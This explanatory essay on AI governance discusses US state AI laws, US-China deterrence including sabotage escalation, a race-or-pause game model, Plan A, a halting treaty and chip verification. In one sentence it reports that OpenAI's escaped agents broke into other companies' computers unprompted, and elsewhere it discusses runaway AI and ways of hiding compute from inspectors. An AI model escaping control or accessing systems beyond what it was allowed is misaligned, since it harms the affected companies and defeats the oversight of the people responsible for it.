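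New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, far too little to deter a company that might gain hundreds of millions by cheating. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

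These laws could still support a slowdown. They produce some of the information a pacing rule would need, and California's law may make some voluntary promises enforceable. If a company wrote a waiting period into its published framework, it would have to keep to it or face a penalty. But the company could drop the waiting period by revising the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

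A new California bill would go much further. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in December 2026. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say it combines a cap on research computing with a waiting period, both starting on 1 April 2027. They think it might provide about a year of extra time, on a quite optimistic estimate. They have advised one of the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral.

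The bill would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ calculations. It would bind the richest companies but might miss a rival that kept its spending below the threshold. Start-ups could use the newest models without waiting, so large developers might also leave research to them and then acquire the results.

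Both limits would affect speed, but the bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. It also exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations. Training methods are improving so quickly that a new model below that size might soon be better at research than a larger one from a few months earlier. A company could then do its research with small new models and hardly slow down. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

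The bill's weakest part is verification. It does not require independent verification of companies' reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect, and the regulator could not audit the reports itself before then. Each company could also choose how to measure its computing power, so it could pick the method that made the share used for research look smallest.

A court could order a company to stop, and the fine for each day of a violation could reach $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The percentage is still blank, but even at 0.1 percent, a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million a day, enough to cancel a $500 million advantage in ten days. However, a fine deters a company only if somebody can discover the violation.

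## Deterrence and agreements between states

An American law would not slow down developers in China, so American companies that held back alone would lose their lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A longer delay would need China's agreement or some way to force China to hold back.

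### How long the American lead would last

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China, the average gap that Epoch AI found, and China keeps going at full speed. If American companies stop completely, their lead is gone in seven months. If they go at half speed, the lead lasts fourteen months, but they make seven months' worth of progress in that time. Either way, they delay their own arrival at superintelligence by seven months.

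The American lead would last longer if Chinese progress slowed too. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that slower American progress would slow China's, because Chinese labs get many of their ideas from American ones. They copy what is public, benefit from leaks and spying, and use distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If half of China's speed came from these sources and rose and fell with American progress, the same lead would allow fourteen months of delay. The true share is unknown.

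A spy who copied the leader's newest model could erase its lead overnight. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says security at the leading labs is far too weak to stop a determined attack by a hostile state. It warns about insiders with family or financial ties to China, and about Chinese components in American data centres that could contain backdoors.

A stolen model still needs chips to run on, and China has far fewer than the United States. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Chinese labs have made up part of the difference by renting Nvidia chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final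 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

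Export controls may therefore let the United States slow down alone for longer. But Kokotajlo thinks they have probably made an agreement less likely, partly because they encourage smuggling. If the Chinese government doesn't know where all the smuggled chips are, it can't prove that it isn't hiding them, even if it wants a deal. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

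### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that is behind could also try to stop the leader by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence based on this threat. It is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, no state tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

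The responses escalate in steps. Rivals first spy on the project to learn how far it has got. They can then sabotage it secretly, for example by having an insider corrupt the training data. If that fails, they can openly hack the data centre or its power supply, and as a last resort bomb it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps clear to one another in advance. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and letting rivals see enough of what happens inside to recognise a dangerous project.

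Unlike a treaty, such deterrence does not require the rivals to trust each other. But they have to judge when an attack is worthwhile. Suppose a rival thinks there is a probability p that a project will give its owner lasting dominance, which would cost the rival 90. If sabotage is certain to work and retaliation would cost 20, the rival gains by attacking when

90p > 20,

which means when p is above 22 percent. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold rises to 44 percent. If nothing short of a missile strike would work, and retaliation for one would cost 60, it rises to 67 percent, even if the strike is certain to succeed.

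The rival would have trouble estimating p, because it cannot use satellites to detect a better algorithm or a model that a lab keeps private. In a runaway, a project might go from looking ordinary to being unstoppable within weeks. There is also no obvious event, like a missile launch, that would make it clear to everyone that a state had gone too far. A leader could advance in steps so small that no single one seemed worth a crisis. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose transparency and a clear escalation ladder to address both problems. That would help, but a rival able to see inside the leader's data centres would already have much of what it needed to check whether the leader was keeping an agreement.

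In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence promising because it would slow both sides down, but they doubt that it could stop progress permanently. They worry most about projects protected well enough to withstand hacking and other sabotage. Only the threat of missiles would then remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. In the example above, the rival would tolerate a much higher chance of being dominated before acting, and would then respond with much more violence.

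Deterrence through sabotage conflicts with protecting AI models from theft. A lab that protects its models from thieves also protects them from saboteurs. Dispersing the work among many sites also makes sabotage harder, because a rival has to find and disable more of them. The United States can hardly leave its labs open to sabotage without leaving them open to theft, so deterrence that relies on hacking may weaken as security improves.

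Even a limited attack could lead to war. The victim might not know who was responsible, or might think the attacker was about to seize the lead. Accidents could also look like attacks. OpenAI's escaped agents broke into other companies' computers without anybody ordering them to. If agents from an American lab did the same to a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing might take it for sabotage. A hotline for AI incidents could let Washington explain what had happened, provided Beijing could check the explanation.

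### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Nobody would need to threaten sabotage if both states preferred to stop. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. Five quantities determine what they gain:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | How far the stronger state is ahead |
| σ | Uncertainty about the technology; a high value makes winning depend more on luck |
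| W | The winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (losing is worth nothing) |
| C | The cost to each state of an uncontrolled superintelligence, where a safe win is worth 1 |
| s | The chance that the winner's AI is safe, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races |

If both make the same choice, the stronger state wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

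A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). Each state's expected payoff is

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C],

where s′ is the rival's safety.

Take two equally strong states, with σ at 0.1, W at 1 and C at 3. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins with a probability of about 0.82. Its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33. Working out the other cases in the same way gives this table, with A's payoff first:

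| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| **A races** | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

If state B pauses, state A does better by pausing (0.50) than by racing (0.33). If B races, A does better by racing (−0.03) than by pausing (−0.19). It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both states to pause, and another for both to race. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust, because each state would pause if it were confident that the other would too.

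With these numbers, a mutual pause is stable once C exceeds about 1.6. Below that, both states race, although they would often do better if neither did. Above about 8.9, each state does best to pause even if its rival races. Reducing the winner's advantage or the predictability of the race lowers both thresholds:

| Case | Mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does above |
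|---|---|---|
| Main example | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| A safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |
| σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |

A large lead can break a moratorium that equal states would keep. If one state is ahead by 0.2 and everything else matches the main example, it has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader now pauses even against a racing rival, because it will probably win anyway. But the laggard's payoff is 0.15 from racing and 0.12 from pausing, so it races, and has a 38 percent chance of overtaking the leader with an AI that may be unsafe. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Subversion. This result suggests that if the United States widened its lead before offering China a pause, it might also have to offer China a share of the benefits.

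A "pause" in this model makes both states' AI perfectly safe, and one of them still wins the race. A real moratorium could last for decades without any winner, so a state that valued superintelligence highly would find it much less attractive than the model's pause. In the model, the states also choose only once, so neither can pause for a month and see what the other does.

Whether states race depends on how large their leaders think C is. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived C is rising, citing expert warnings, safety summits and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But public concern may not change what presidents believe. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated it as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to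 *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In the main example, if China put C at 1 and the United States put it at 3, both would race, because China would gain by racing whatever the United States did, and the United States would then rather race than pause alone.

### Plan A and the deliberate spread of superintelligence

Most proposals for slowing down AI leave open who should eventually have superintelligence, but the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, takes a position. Its Plan A is a recommendation written as a story, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, shortly before AI would have taken over AI research. They let AI improve slowly until the mid-2030s, when it is about as good as the best human experts. They then pause while huge numbers of these AIs, under close guard, work on making superintelligence safe. By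 the time superintelligence arrives in 2040, dozens of companies around the world have reached the frontier.

Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, reduces it to four principles in the interview with 80,000 Hours:

- Governments forbid runaway self-improvement.
- Companies publish everything they do in AI research, though conversations with customers stay private.
- Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders.
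- The United States and China can each destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal.

The first two principles produce the third. If nobody can pull away and everybody can read the leaders' research, followers catch up by themselves. Openness also helps to enforce the first principle. A government inspector might fail to notice that a supposed safety experiment was making an AI stronger, but rival companies would read the same records and have a strong reason to object. As in Gan's model, a company that cannot keep a lead has less reason to race.

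But published algorithms also help anyone running a secret project, so the plan holds back new algorithms and gets most of its progress from additional chips, which a secret project cannot copy. The added chips make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. In Kokotajlo's example, companies that were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033 because of the new chips. That is why the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction."

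They suggest two ways to arrange this. Chips in each country could need a regular code from the other country to keep working. Or the United States could build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China could build its own in one such as Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking anyone's homeland. Like MAIM, this arrangement deters a state by threatening its AI projects, but the two sides agree on the means beforehand and try to avoid bloodshed.

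According to Kokotajlo's interviewer, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that a country would carry out a threat to destroy its rival's chips. If the United States destroyed China's chips, it would lose its own in return, when much of its economy might depend on them. Chinese leaders could break the deal and bet that Washington would not respond. Kokotajlo replies that the harm to both sides is meant to be great, so that nobody destroys data centres over a trade dispute, and that a country facing complete defeat would still do it. This leaves a wide range of dangerous projects that are not quite frightening enough to provoke retaliation. In the earlier sabotage example, raising the losses from retaliation from 20 to 60 meant that a rival would accept up to a 67 percent chance of being dominated before it retaliated.

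Davidson would instead halt chip production and let software improve. If such a deal collapsed, companies would need years to build the missing data centres, so they could not race as fast. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. New designs are also more likely than extra copies of old ones to make existing safety methods fail. With plenty of chips, companies could run a safe design even if it needed ten times as much computing power.

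One critic of openness, replying to the AI Futures Project, expects researchers to discover a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If they published it, controls on large data centres would be useless. This critic would let only vetted researchers see advanced work, with Chinese officials present in American labs and vice versa. Another participant objected that both governments would then know of the discovery, and each could secretly use it. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A does try to slow such discoveries, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI is safe. Neither openness nor restricted access would be stable after such a discovery, so both depend on its not happening soon.

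Other objections are political. In a comment on the launch post by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), Csaba Tóth argues that a government convinced of the danger would probably take over the AI companies. Kokotajlo admits that Chinese leaders probably do not worry much about losing control of AI and think that time is on their side. They might accept a deal only once they realised that they were not going to catch up. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, notes that such agreements can be short-lived. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. This is one reason he wants to reach safe superintelligence within a decade or two instead of pausing indefinitely.

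Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent. Each part of the plan makes up for the dangers of another, so a partial version could be worse than none. Governments might well agree to build more chips and share research, which bring immediate benefits, but put off the limits on self-improvement and the means of destruction.

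### Stopping altogether or staying ahead

A treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop the development of superintelligence instead of spreading it. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit slightly below what some open-weight models needed in 2025. Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ calculations would require approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

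The treaty would also restrict research, which makes it the most intrusive of these proposals. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run small enough to need no approval could, in a little over four years, match one that the treaty bans today. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the invention of the transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. Besides counting chips, inspectors would therefore interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

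The coalition would begin with export controls and sanctions against states that stayed outside, and could ultimately disrupt a project by other means. The halt would last until there was a strong record of success in making AI safe, which might take decades. Kokotajlo takes a complete shutdown seriously but expects Plan A to be more stable, because a secret project would eventually take the lead if everyone else stopped, while the open projects under Plan A could stay ahead of it.

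Many people in Washington prefer a third course, in which the United States and its allies stay ahead. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Amodei proposes that democracies slow down together, as far as their lead allows, and then negotiate with China.

| | Plan A | Treaty of Scher and colleagues | Keeping a democratic lead |
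|---|---|---|---|
| **When superintelligence arrives** | Around 2040, later if it is not yet safe | Perhaps not for decades | Before China can build it |
| **Research** | Public | Restricted | Secret from rivals |
| **Computing power** | Grows under inspection | Inspectors watch it; large training runs are illegal | Grows at home while export controls limit it abroad |
| **Who has the strongest AI** | Dozens of companies in many countries | Nobody goes beyond the present level | A few companies or one government |

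The case for a lead is strongest if China would misuse superintelligence and no agreement with it could last. A lead also gives a state some time to act carefully, which it would not have if it were level with its rival. But a seven-month lead allows only that much time, or somewhat more if China slows down too, and the leading state must be willing to use it for safety. Chinese leaders would also have their strongest reason for sabotage if they saw the United States approaching permanent superiority. Kokotajlo adds that victory might not preserve American democracy, since a president or chief executive who commanded the only army of superintelligences would hardly need voters' support.

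### How inspectors could check computing power

Plan A and the treaty both require each side to know what nearly all of the other's AI chips are doing. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why computing power is a good thing to inspect. Unlike ideas, it is measurable and concentrated in a few companies.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the monitoring of AI chips into watching known chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones. Watching known chips is the most straightforward. Inspectors could work inside the data centre and install tamper-proof cameras. They could also measure the power the chips draw and the data that pass between them, which helps distinguish training a new model from serving customers. A company would declare what it had run, and inspectors could repeat part of the work to check the result. If doubts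 remained, they could have the chips switched off.

New chips are also fairly easy to track, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the specialised memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies and at Chinese factories could record each chip and track it to its data centre.

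Hidden chips are the weak point. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. How easily inspectors could find a hidden data centre depends on its size:

| Size, in H100-equivalents | Power needed | What is visible from outside |
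|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building, which is unusual |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Coolers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In a test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold of 10,000 rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

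The owner of a large data centre could try to hide it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions underwater sites and training spread across many small sites. A hidden site would not need the public electricity grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding the largest would be difficult. The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is far below anything a satellite could detect, so enforcing it would depend on sales records, spies and whistleblowers.

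A small secret project might not matter for a long time. The AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5 percent of existing chips and, according to Alexander, estimates that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In one branch of the scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents under a hydroelectric dam, while the world has about 200 million. If half of the world's total goes to research, the open projects have 200 times as much computing power as the secret one. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who still fears the secret project should fear the present race even more, because if 500,000 chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could do it within months.

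That argument holds while the open projects keep advancing, as they do in Plan A. Under a complete halt, the secret project only has to make progress, however slowly. Both kinds of agreement also become harder to enforce over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, work that takes 100,000 H100s today will take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. Inspectors would then have to find a building that looks like a supermarket from above. Governments therefore gain more by starting to count chips soon than by waiting until they agree on what to limit.

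### What governments had agreed by December 2026

So far, governments have agreed to talk about AI but not to slow it down. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement removed one possible route to accidental war without limiting any company's research. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the Chinese tend to regard any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap".

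Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold talks between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, described a more specific plan for a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) went further, reporting an agreement to establish shared guardrails for advanced models, while sales of Nvidia's chips remained in dispute.

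Keeping dangerous models from terrorists is probably the easiest subject for the United States and China to begin with, because both can want this without giving up anything in their own race. It could also lead to further cooperation, since any government that wants to do this has to improve security at its labs and know where its chips are. But according to Tsinghua CISS, a research centre on international security in Beijing, China has not publicly set out clear aims for the talks, which leaves the United States to propose much of the agenda.

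Other governments have tried to act without the United States and China, the two leading powers. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The warnings might help companies learn from one another's accidents, but an agreement cannot slow the race without the two countries that lead it.

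Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The appeal is not binding, and even if governments met the deadline, they would not have a framework until late 2027. A few days before the appeal, Trump had told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).
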